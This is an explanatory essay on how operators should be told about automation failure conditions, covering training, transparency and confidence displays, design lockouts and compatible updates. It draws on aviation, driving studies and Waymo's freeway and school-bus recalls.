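Telling operators when the automation would fail changed their opinions of it more consistently than it changed their performance. Trust or reported reliance shifted in the studies of air traffic controllers, traffic-flow tools, camouflaged soldiers and drone teams. Three of these studies compared performance with and without a warning. Only the traffic-flow study found a benefit, and only at high workload.

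This is partly what we would expect from the fog example. Even recognizing fog perfectly added only four percentage points, similar to the gain from onboarding in the traffic-light task. Novices may not be accurate enough on their own to gain that much.

Small samples also make the null results hard to interpret. With eight people in each group, a simple comparison has only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large. An 80% chance would require about 26 people per group. Testing each person repeatedly, as Woroch and colleagues did, provides more information from the same number of people, but eight trained participants are still a small sample from which to draw a conclusion about training.

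Instruction may be most useful for patterns that people would rarely discover on their own. The FAA pattern required participants to combine an algorithm's name with a direction of flight. The StarCraft players also improved after receiving explanations, but not measurably through experience alone. Instruction is less useful to an experienced controller who already suspects that a conflict detector does badly when aircraft leave their flight plans.

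### How long a warning lasts

Participants in the FAA study used their training within a session of about two and a half hours, with a reference card beside them. The drone teams had about seven hours. Operators may need to remember a warning months after they hear it, and the best evidence about longer periods comes from drivers.

Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied 51 people in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a set distance from the one in front. One group read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised description that left out its problems, and a third read about problems that never occurred. All three groups then used the same system to drive the same 56-kilometre motorway route three times within six weeks.

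As the drivers gained experience, their understanding of the system converged on that of the correctly informed group. Problems they had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models. This corrected the mental models of the group given false warnings, but drivers could forget a true warning about a rare failure in the same way.

Three uneventful drives of 56 kilometres are weak evidence that a rare failure does not exist. Suppose a sensor fault occurs at random once every 1,000 kilometres on average. A driver would have about an 85% chance of covering all 168 kilometres without meeting one. A driver who initially thought the warning was 50% likely to be true should still think it about 46% likely after the three drives. One who now dismisses the warning altogether has given those drives far too much weight and might need refresher training.

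Trust and acceptance rose steadily among drivers who had read the correct description, even though they encountered the system's problems. Both fell among drivers who had read the idealised version, which left those problems out, and did not recover over the three drives. Drivers evidently tolerated failures better when they had known about them in advance.

A partial list of failures is also risky if operators treat it as complete. Suppose an operator can check 200 vessels in every 1,000 and, having learned about fog, checks only the foggy ones. A software update then adds 30 errors in clear weather. The operator will examine none of these new errors, whereas checking at random would cover about six. Moving 20 of the 200 checks to clear weather would miss about eight of the 80 errors in fog and find only one or two clear-weather errors per 1,000 vessels. But over several thousand vessels,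 those few errors could be the operator's only sign that the training is out of date.

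## What should the display show while the operator is deciding?

An operator may forget a warning from training, and a software update can make it wrong. A display can supply current information at the moment when the operator has to accept or reject a recommendation. Researchers use the term transparency for interface information about what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, but they apply it to displays that have little in common. Four kinds of information could help an operator anticipate a failure:

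| Information | Example for the vessel aid | What the operator can do with it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure condition | Visibility is 400 metres | Become careful before the first error | The gauge is faulty, or another condition matters more |
| The automation's reasoning | The parts of the hull that resemble a tanker | Check the reasoning against the image | The reasoning uses the same bad data as the answer |
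| Its stated confidence | Tanker, 90% | Decide how much checking the answer deserves | The model is confident about something unlike its training data |
| Its distance from a limit | The vessel is at 3.8 km and the camera's range is 4 km | Prepare to take over | The display covers the wrong limit |

None of this helps unless it changes what the operator does. For someone who either accepts the advice or works alone, the best possible accuracy with a display is

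Σ p(s) × max(R(s), a(s))

where s is what the display shows, p(s) is how often it shows that, R(s) is the aid's reliability in those cases and a(s) is the operator's own accuracy in them. In the earlier fog example, a visibility reading would raise this from 90% to 94%, but it would add nothing for an operator who does no better in fog than the aid.

### The failure condition

*Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (Rovira and colleagues, 2014) describes the closest experiment to showing an operator a condition, such as fog, that affects the automation's reliability. Its 17 participants had to reassign surveillance resources quickly and replan their routes. They worked without an aid, with a planning aid that was right 80% of the time, or with a version of that aid that also showed the state of factors affecting its reliability.

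Good advice improved surveillance coverage compared with working by hand, while bad advice made performance worse. The contextual information offset some of that loss. The evidence is modest because only 17 people took part, but it supports the idea that operators can use a visible condition to judge whether an algorithm's data suit the situation.

Other researchers have added notes about uncertainty to displays for controlling drones, for instance that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in an unknown way. These notes sometimes helped people accept good advice, but the displays also showed explanations of the aid's reasoning, so it is hard to separate the two effects. The operator also still has to work out how much less reliable the advice has become.

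A display that shows current conditions can fail along with the automation. If software estimates visibility from the same camera that the vessel classification aid uses, a dirty lens could spoil both the classification and the visibility warning. The dirty lens would not affect a separate visibility gauge.

### The automation's reasoning

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of each criterion varied between missions, and local factors such as rain changed the vehicles' scores. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant factor, miscalculated a factor's effect, or both.

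For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each criterion. For the other half, it also showed the aid's scores as bar charts, with a symbol for every local factor in the calculation. A student could find an oversight by noticing that a factor on the map had no symbol on the chart. The students who saw no confidence information performed as follows; the overall accuracy is calculated from the other figures:

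| | Weights only | Weights and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.8% | 86.5% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The charts helped students accept correct advice, with a medium to large effect (d = 0.70), and sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18 (d = 0.39). They hardly helped students catch bad advice, perhaps because it is easier to see that a calculation looks sensible than to notice a missing symbol. Students who found an error still couldn't be sure the recommendation was wrong, because the aid also made harmless errors in 10% of the missions where its recommendation was right.

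*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports a similar imbalance from a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. Transparency reduced people's errors much more in routine work (an effect size of 1.02) than when the automation failed (0.44). It also increased their dependence on the automation more during failures (0.92) than in routine work (0.22), which is the opposite of what operators need if the automation's output is bad.

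Short's own experiments tested whether raw data help people judge a recommendation. Students read snowfall forecasts and advised a school on whether to close, which was the right decision if at least six inches fell. Each student made 20 decisions. For 10 of them, the display also showed icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm and the wind. Following the forecasts led to the right decision 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the student's group.

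In the first experiment, with 208 students, the icons always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. This can happen in practice when a program handles its data correctly but the weather is hard to predict. The icons gave students more to interpret but could not help them spot a bad forecast, and the extra data lowered their odds of a correct decision by roughly 30% (p < 0.001).

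In the second experiment, with 163 students, the icons matched the snow that actually fell, so they could contradict a bad forecast. Students now followed the forecasts less often (p < 0.001), but their accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.29). They evidently rejected good forecasts as well as bad ones. The icons were also hard to interpret. Two icons pointing to heavy snow could mean four to six inches, so either decision could be correct, and nobody had explained this to the students.

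Even so, about 80% of the students in each experiment made only favourable comments about the extra data. More than half wrongly thought the forecasts that came with it were more accurate. Designers who choose a display by asking users what they prefer could therefore pick one that makes users worse at the task.

### Stated confidence

A confidence rating takes less time to read than an explanation. In the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, 67 of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate.

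The students relied more on the aid when its label showed high confidence. They accepted 91% of its correct advice, compared with 87% when it was somewhat confident, and rejected 64% of its wrong advice, compared with 74%. But the labels didn't help overall, as students with and without them had almost the same sensitivity.

Students who saw the labels could have done somewhat better. In 20 practice missions without the aid, students were right about 83% of the time. Someone that accurate should accept all advice labelled 90% and decide alone when the label is 60%. Each label appeared in half the missions, so this policy would give 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 86.5%. The students who had labels but no bar charts reached only about 83%. Even when the label was 90%, they were right 86% of the time, and they would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

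An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, on pilots' decisions about ice on the aircraft, was more encouraging. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the aid in that experiment was right 89% of the time at high confidence and only 25% at low confidence. Confidence labels are easier to use when low confidence means the advice is usually wrong. If there are two possible answers, a pilot who always does the opposite of advice that is right 25% of the time will be right 75% of the time. If the advice were right 60% of the time, doing the opposite would be right only 40% of the time.

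The second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* had a much weaker signal. Half of its 56 students saw a confidence rating beside the aid's advice on which way to turn the ship. The ratings were lower on the harder problems, where the aid made more errors:

| Difficulty | Stated confidence | Actual reliability | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
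| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Students with ratings followed the aid's turn recommendations 75% of the time, and those without followed them 72% of the time. The data were about three times as likely if the ratings had no effect as if they had one, which is weak evidence for no effect. When the aid was wrong, students with ratings followed its advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those without, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

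The confidence ratings put the problems in the right order but made them look too similar. Reliability differed by 41 percentage points, while the ratings differed by only about ten. Someone who took the ratings literally would have expected advice that was never wrong to be wrong more than a fifth of the time. Students may also have judged difficulty from the ships' positions, in which case the rating repeated something they could already see.

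A learned model can be much more misleading than this outside its training conditions. Many classifiers compute a score z for each class and convert the scores into percentages:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum covers all the classes. If an image gives the six vessel classes scores of 6, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first class gets about 97%. The percentages always add up to 100, so the model has to divide them among the six classes even if the camera is pointing at an iceberg. Nothing in the formula measures how much the image resembles the training photographs.

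Engineers can adjust confidence scores so that answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time on test images. If all those images were taken in clear weather, the scores may be inaccurate in fog. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that people act on confidence information, which is a problem in the rare cases where it is wrong because the automation has missed something. The left altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had a simple version of this defect when it marked a height of -8 feet as usable.

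### The distance from a limit

Some failures happen because a situation demands more than the automation can deliver. The adaptive cruise control tested by Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, could brake at no more than 0.28 g, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. If the car in front holds a steady speed, the distance needed to stop closing on it is

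d = v² / (2a)

where v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration. Closing at 10 metres per second, the cruise control needs about 18 metres. At 20 metres per second it needs about 73, but a car travelling at 108 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds has only 45. Drivers may notice the problem late, because the gap can shrink gradually at first.

Seppelt and Lee put these relationships on a small dashboard screen. A yellow shape moved down as the gap to the car in front shrank, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and wider as the closing speed rose. It was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver's car was catching up, and a trapezoid when the car in front was pulling away. Fixed dashed lines marked the limits of the automatic braking, so a driver could watch the shape approach them.

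Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 drivers in a simulator. In heavy traffic, drivers with the display relied on the cruise control more appropriately and switched it off before they had to. When a situation exceeded the cruise control's braking limits, they braked faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed. Seppelt and Lee conclude that informing drivers continuously may work better than warning them at the last moment. They may be right, but they compared the display with no display, so the experiment doesn't show that it works better than a warning.

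The display also covered failures in which rain temporarily blocked the radar. The shape faded from bright yellow to grey as the rain became heavier, and it froze whenever the signal was lost. Seppelt and Lee report improved reliance in traffic but not in rain. One reason may be that a driver could see the car in front brake and know that the cruise control would reach its limit, whereas in rain a failure became more likely but the driver could not tell when it would happen. A driver could also mistake a frozen shape for a steady gap.

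A driver might also take the absence of a warning as a sign that the automation can cope. In an NHTSA study of owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, only two participants understood that their own system did not detect stopped vehicles. Showing drivers the braking limit would not necessarily help, because if the radar software filters out a stopped car, a display that uses the same data may show an empty road.

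### Why the experiments disagree

Whether the displayed information helps depends partly on whether people can use it to check the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues showed the aid's calculation next to the information needed to verify it. In Short's first experiment, the data on the screen could only confirm the forecast, so checking them wasted effort. The students in the second experiment had better data but could not interpret them well enough to benefit.

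Time pressure can make a label more or less useful. The students who chose vehicles had 25 seconds per mission and no other task, so they could check every recommendation and had little need for a label. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a definite one, have helped people who were also doing a second task. Similarly, the traffic-flow training in the FAA study improved performance only at high workload.

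A longer explanation can do harm under the same pressure. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous simulated tasks, with automation that could take over some of the work. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload (η² = 0.35, where 0.14 counts as large), and they understood the situation better without this information (η² = 0.29). The paper recommends showing it selectively or on demand. The result may not apply to a single recommendation that the operator has time to consider, but a coastguard operator in fog could easily be as busy as those aviators.

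Difficult tasks limit what any display can achieve. If the ship aid is right on 59% of hard problems and a student on 55%, the student should still follow the aid, even though the display shows low confidence. The researchers expected students to depend on the aid more when problems were harder, but students depended on it less. The researchers suggest that students were overconfident in their own ability, though the aid's errors also gave students some reason for caution.

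The displays also differed in whether there was a failure condition to reveal. The cruise control reached its limit when traffic ahead braked hard, and drivers could watch this happen. In the vehicle experiment, the researchers assigned confidence labels to missions at random within fixed proportions, so students could not connect a label with anything they saw in the mission.

In Short's experiments, the forecast itself contained the most useful clue. Every forecast error that pointed to the wrong decision occurred when the forecast was between four and seven inches. Within that range, the better forecasts were right 86% of the time and the worse ones 57%. Students followed forecasts more readily the further they were from six inches. A note that the forecast was close to the limit might have helped more than four weather cues, though Short did not test this.

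These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to give people the same task with the same automation errors, and vary which of the four kinds of information they see and how much time they have.

### Mumaw's argument about cockpits

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) argues that many apparent failures of cockpit automation are failures to inform the crew. For the automation to be an effective crew member, he argues, pilots need to know its current state and targets, anything that limits its ability to reach those targets, and whether it is nearing the edge of its operating range. They also need to know whether its data are valid, whether its behaviour makes sense in the circumstances, and how to intervene.

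The autothrottle message on flight 1951 was technically correct, but it was ambiguous and left out much of what the crew needed to know. A display that followed Mumaw's list might have shown that the autothrottle was holding the engines at idle for touchdown, that it was using a height of -8 feet, and that the other altimeter read about 2,000 feet. A reasonableness check could have flagged a landing flare at about 2,000 feet.

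Pilots can miss or misunderstand a mode name even when the display shows it correctly. The main flight display on Boeing aircraft draws a temporary green box around a new mode, yet Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of these changes. Some pilots also wrongly believed that every vertical navigation mode took its target altitude from the flight plan, so they could read the mode's name correctly and still expect the wrong behaviour.

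*Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) proposes adding an "interpreter" display to existing cockpits, with a simple graphic showing what the autopilot and related systems are doing and what they will do next. Mumaw attributes the lack of improvement in cockpit interfaces to economics. Manufacturers want pilots to fly several versions of an aircraft with the same qualification, and a redesign could make certification riskier and training more expensive. A supplementary screen would avoid some of these obstacles but would give pilots another display to look at.

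The argument is persuasive for flight 1951, where a pilot with the right information had a simple remedy, but it fits the 737 MAX less well. A display that identified MCAS and the faulty sensor would have helped the crew of Lion Air flight 610, but the automation's repeated action on a single sensor was also a fault. Boeing's later comparison of the two sensors prevents some false activations without requiring a busy crew to diagnose anything. Designers also can't make a display describe a failure they did not foresee, though they can show enough of the automation's inputs and actions for the crew to see that something is wrong.

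### A display for the fog aid

The following design is an untested illustration with invented figures. It assumes the same aid as before and an operator who is right 80% of the time in all weather.

As fog thickens, the display shows, for example, that visibility is 1.4 km and falling by 0.2 km every ten minutes, and that the aid's record is worse below 1 km. The visibility reading comes from a gauge that does not use the aid's camera. If the trend continues, the operator has 20 minutes to finish routine work or ask a colleague for help before visibility reaches 1 km. When it drops below 1 km, a marker appears beside the recommendation, where the operator is already looking.

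The marker's value depends on how well operators recognise fog without it. An operator who notices 70% of foggy cases, and wrongly takes over in 10% of clear ones, brings the team's accuracy to 91.4%. If the marker raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to 2%, accuracy becomes

0.90 + 0.04 × 0.95 − 0.14 × 0.02 = 0.935

or about 21 more correct classifications per 1,000 vessels. Designers shouldn't set the marker to appear in every light mist, because false alarms in clear weather do more damage than missed fog.

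The operator classifies the vessel first, and the display then shows the aid's answer. This order keeps the aid's suggestion from influencing the operator's initial judgement, a sensible precaution given Shi and colleagues' results. The display also shows the aid's record in fog beside the answer, "right on 120 of 200 checked vessels". The model's confidence of 97% is left off the main screen because engineers calibrated it on clear-weather images.

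The main screen also shows the distance to the vessel and any conflict with other data, such as a supposed tanker moving at 40 knots. Another button highlights the parts of the image that most affected the answer. If those parts show cranes on the shore, the operator has a good reason to reject the answer. An operator with six vessels waiting can ignore the button and work from the record alone.

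The advice could be more useful if it took distance into account. Suppose 80 of every 200 foggy vessels are close, and the aid classifies 72 of those correctly but only 48 of the 120 distant ones. An operator who takes over for every foggy vessel will classify 160 correctly. One who follows the aid on close vessels and takes over on distant ones will get 72 close and 96 distant vessels right, for a total of 168, which raises the team's overall accuracy from 94% to 94.8%. This works only if the operator is equally accurate at both distances, so the display should show the operator's record as well as the aid's.

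Once a patrol or harbour office confirms the vessel's class, the display shows the correct answer beside the operator's and the aid's. The software adds the result to the record for that visibility and distance, and counts unchecked vessels separately. Suppose staff confirm 50 of 200 foggy vessels and find that the aid was right on 30. The display should show "30 of 50 checked, 150 unchecked". If the software counted every unchecked answer as correct, it would show 180 of 200, making the aid appear 90% reliable in fog.

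The patrol should also check some vessels at random, including ones the aid has told it to ignore, because a record built only from suspicious vessels will miss the smugglers that got through. More checks also give a more precise estimate of the aid's reliability. If the aid is right on 12 of 20 vessels, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, while 120 of 200 narrows the range to between 53% and 67%. Showing "12 of 20" instead of "60%" gives the operator a hint of this uncertainty. After a software update, the display starts a new count and keeps the old one visible, labeled with the previous version's number, so that 200 results from the old model don't hide the first 20 from the new one.

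## What must designers and organisations do that operators cannot?

If a company knows its automation fails in fog, it should presumably fix the automation or switch it off in fog, rather than ask operators to remember the problem. Safety engineers broadly agree. Under ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery, designers should remove a hazard if they can, guard against what remains, and rely on warnings only for the rest.

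In the fog example, suppose engineers connect the aid to a visibility gauge and program it to give no recommendations in fog. The operator then classifies every foggy vessel. If the operator is right about 80% of them, the team's overall accuracy is 94%, even on a new recruit's first day. Without this lockout, the team would reach 94% only if the operator never failed to recognise fog. But if the operator is right about only half of the foggy vessels, the lockout lowers the team's accuracy to 88%, below the 90% it would get by always following the aid. The organisation therefore has to measure how well its operators classify vessels unaided before it introduces a lockout.

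### Holding operators responsible

Amy Pritchett, an engineer who studies air transport safety, objects to leaving operators to handle automation failures, on practical and ethical grounds. A pilot is legally responsible for the flight, whatever the automation does. People often justify automation as a way to eliminate human error, yet when it fails they blame the pilot for not switching it off soon enough. They attribute the problem to complacency, as if everything would work as long as operators paid attention.

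Pritchett would first ask whether a person could have told that the automation was failing, given the information on display and what operators know about the system. She would then ask whether that person still had time to take control and recover. Her second test amounts to a condition:

time to notice + time to take over + time to recover < time until harm

No operator, however attentive, can meet this condition if a failure gives no sign until the harm occurs. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 did have signs, but had no information about the function causing them.

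Monitoring also takes work that designers may forget to count. To check only the automation's results, operators need enough expertise to recognise a bad one. If they also check its inputs, they are close to doing the whole task in parallel. Pritchett cites a 2019 study by IJtsma in which adding robots to spacewalks could take more of the astronauts' time than doing the work themselves.

Aircraft engine controllers avoid the problem because nobody supervises them in flight. Pilots can't intervene, so their only decision is whether to take off. Regulators therefore examine these systems with particular care before approving them. Pritchett regards nearly all other cockpit automation, and Tesla's Autopilot, as systems that a responsible person must constantly monitor.

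Her argument limits what operators can fairly be blamed for, but it is still useful for them to know the conditions under which automation fails. She points out that operators rarely need to know why automation has failed before they act, because their immediate task is to get back to a stable state, often by doing the job by hand. Knowing these conditions helps earlier, when operators are deciding whether to use the automation and how closely to watch it.

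### Why operators still need to know

Engineers cannot remove every limit. A better camera would work in thicker fog, but some fog would still be too thick for it. Adding radar might help, although the aid would then have radar's weaknesses too.

Fixes take time to arrive. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late, and a warning that gave the 20-hour limit could have protected the barracks in the meantime. Other failure conditions are unknown when a product goes on sale, and operators may be the first to encounter them. A company that told operators nothing about weaknesses would also make new ones harder for them to recognise.

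### Restricting where the automation works

An organisation can confine automation to its operational design domain. This works only if a person or a reliable device can tell where that domain ends.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has struggled to keep its cars from driving into freeway construction zones. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after such incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Kelety (2026), *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said the November incidents came despite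 an earlier restriction and after corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The freeway ban is much easier to enforce than a ban on construction zones alone, because a car can tell from a map whether it is on a freeway, while these cars had failed to recognise construction zones. But the freeway ban rules out far more trips, including every trip on a clear freeway, and it does nothing about construction zones on ordinary streets, where Waymo continues to operate.

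### Unfamiliar inputs and early handovers

A list of excluded conditions cannot include conditions nobody has thought of. Engineers can partly compensate with software that measures how much each new input differs from the training data. A common method converts each image into an embedding, finds the nearest training images, and raises a flag if they are too far away. An iceberg should then trigger a flag, even if the classifier is 97% confident that it is a tanker.

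The detector's threshold is hard to set because unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those along with 5% of the familiar ones. It will raise 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% will be correct. An operator who finds that most flags are false may start to ignore them.

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can also miss errors on familiar ones. The vessel aid that labels ships as tankers because of red cranes makes its mistakes on images that closely resemble its training photographs, so the detector would not flag them.

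Detecting a problem doesn't help if the automation then responds wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane on a faster road that could be too flooded to drive through.

Automation that relies on a person to take over must warn them early enough to act. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres per second, so a driver who needs ten seconds to understand the situation and act must get the warning 300 metres before the roadworks. If the camera can detect traffic cones only from 120 metres away, the driver has four seconds. Designers can make the car slow down as soon as its confidence in what it detects drops, or give it a map of planned roadworks. They can also make it warn on weaker evidence, but then more of its warnings will be false.

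Pritchett argues that automation should act like a good subordinate, who warns a supervisor of trouble in advance. She wants machines to check odd sensor readings and report when a design assumption no longer holds.

### Passing on what one crew learns

An organisation can see patterns that no single operator could. The aid described earlier is wrong about one vessel in 1,000 in fog and one in 10,000 in clear weather. One operator sees too few errors in two years to establish a pattern, but fifty operators together would see about 120 errors among 120,000 vessels in fog and 48 among 480,000 in clear weather, which leaves little doubt that the aid is worse in fog.

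Pooling requires operators to record the weather whenever the aid is wrong, and the organisation to count the cases where nothing went wrong. Without that count, the 48 errors in clear weather would make clear weather look more dangerous than it is. Operators also have to notice the errors, so pooling won't reveal the smugglers whom nobody inspected.

People report more if they don't expect to be punished for it. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send reports to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. These reports are good for discovering problems but are poor evidence of how common they are, because reporting is voluntary and some crews report far more than others.

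The findings then have to reach other crews in a form they can use. The Heathrow and Damascus crews never logged the Turkish Airlines fault, and the Patriot office sent a warning too vague to act on.

### When an update moves the errors

An organisation that finds a weakness and corrects it can still harm the team, because its operators have adapted to the old weakness. Suppose engineers retrain the fog aid on many more foggy photographs. The new version is far better in fog but slightly worse in clear weather:

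| | Old aid | New aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right in clear weather | 97.5% | 94% |
| Right in fog | 60% | 99% |
| Right overall | 90% | 95% |
| Team, if the operator takes over in fog | 94% | 91.2% |
| Team, if the operator always follows the aid | 90% | 95% |

The update halves the aid's errors. But an operator who doesn't know about it will keep taking over in fog, and the team's accuracy will fall from 94% to 91.2%. To benefit, the operator has to stop habitually taking over in fog, which used to be the right choice.

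In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she accepts bad advice about them.

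In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people. An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right about every case in which the user trusted the old version and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if it is right about everything the old version got right, whatever any user believed. Few real updates achieve that, so they also define a score:

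C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

They tested the effect on online workers who played a game with an AI called Marvin. Marvin judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. A worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The worker could instead have the answer computed, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, a worker had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

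Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the error boundary stayed the same. For others, it changed compatibly, for instance from blue squares to small blue squares, or incompatibly, so that Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right. Compatible updates improved the team's score. Workers given an incompatible update had to learn a new boundary, so they did worse than workers whose Marvin was never updated.

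A worker who knows the original boundary perfectly earns 3.2 cents per object on average. After a compatible update, the same habits still earn 3.2 cents, and learning the new boundary adds only 0.2 cents. If an incompatible update puts all of Marvin's errors outside the old boundary, those habits earn just 0.2 cents. The loss is this large partly because the game penalises mistakes unusually heavily, and the harm would be smaller where penalties are lower.

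Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three kinds of prediction:

| Prediction | Score for a simple model (logistic regression) | Score for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an offender will reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

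Increasing the training set from 200 to 5,000 examples improved every model, but the updated simple model for predicting hospital deaths got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Most updates to a product already in use are smaller, so they may preserve more of the earlier model's correct answers.

A high score can also be misleading. The fog aid's update would score between 0.94 and 0.97, yet it lowers the team's performance by almost three percentage points. Accurate models make few errors, so the score stays high even if every remaining error is new. Developers also need to check where the new errors occur and whether operators have learned to trust the aid there.

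To reduce new errors, Bansal and colleagues change what the model minimises during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

With λ equal to 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice. In the experiments, compatibility could rise at first with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more. Another method tested was training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but this encourages it to copy the old mistakes.

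A developer may reasonably decide that a large improvement is worth some new errors. The organisation should then tell operators what has changed and let them practise with the new version before they depend on it. In the fog example, it could explain the change in one sentence by telling operators that the aid is now better than they are in fog.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have no driver who could learn a failure pattern, so the company has to find it. In 2025 a software update introduced a new failure pattern across the whole fleet. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and wait until it has finished, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

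Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Combined with the older feature, the new predictions could lead a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

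| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo later traced to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to correct the software outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction in every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
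| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped at a bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. The file listed only this incident and none reported by the manufacturer. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been others.

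Much of the later evidence came from the buses. School Transportation News reported that Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of them in 2024. None of the incidents caused a collision, so a system that collected only crash reports would have missed them all.

Waymo corrected every car less than three weeks after finding the cause. Changing the habits of 3,000 human drivers would take much longer. The correction was meant to stop cars from putting the need to clear the way above the duty to wait for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all from before 15 November.

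But the incidents continued. Austin had documented 19 by early December and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), but that count begins before the August release, so it may include incidents with other causes.

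At least one of the later incidents happened differently, because the software handed the decision to a person in good time and the person got it wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out.

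Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). That could be true on average, but a fault in shared software can endanger children at any bus stop the fleet passes, rather than at just one, as a careless driver would.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons of school days. This restriction would not have depended on the cars recognising anything. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused to suspend service and said that its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Atlanta's district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they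 saw a Waymo near a stop. Because the cars had no drivers, bus drivers who had never chosen to work with the automation had to anticipate the failure.

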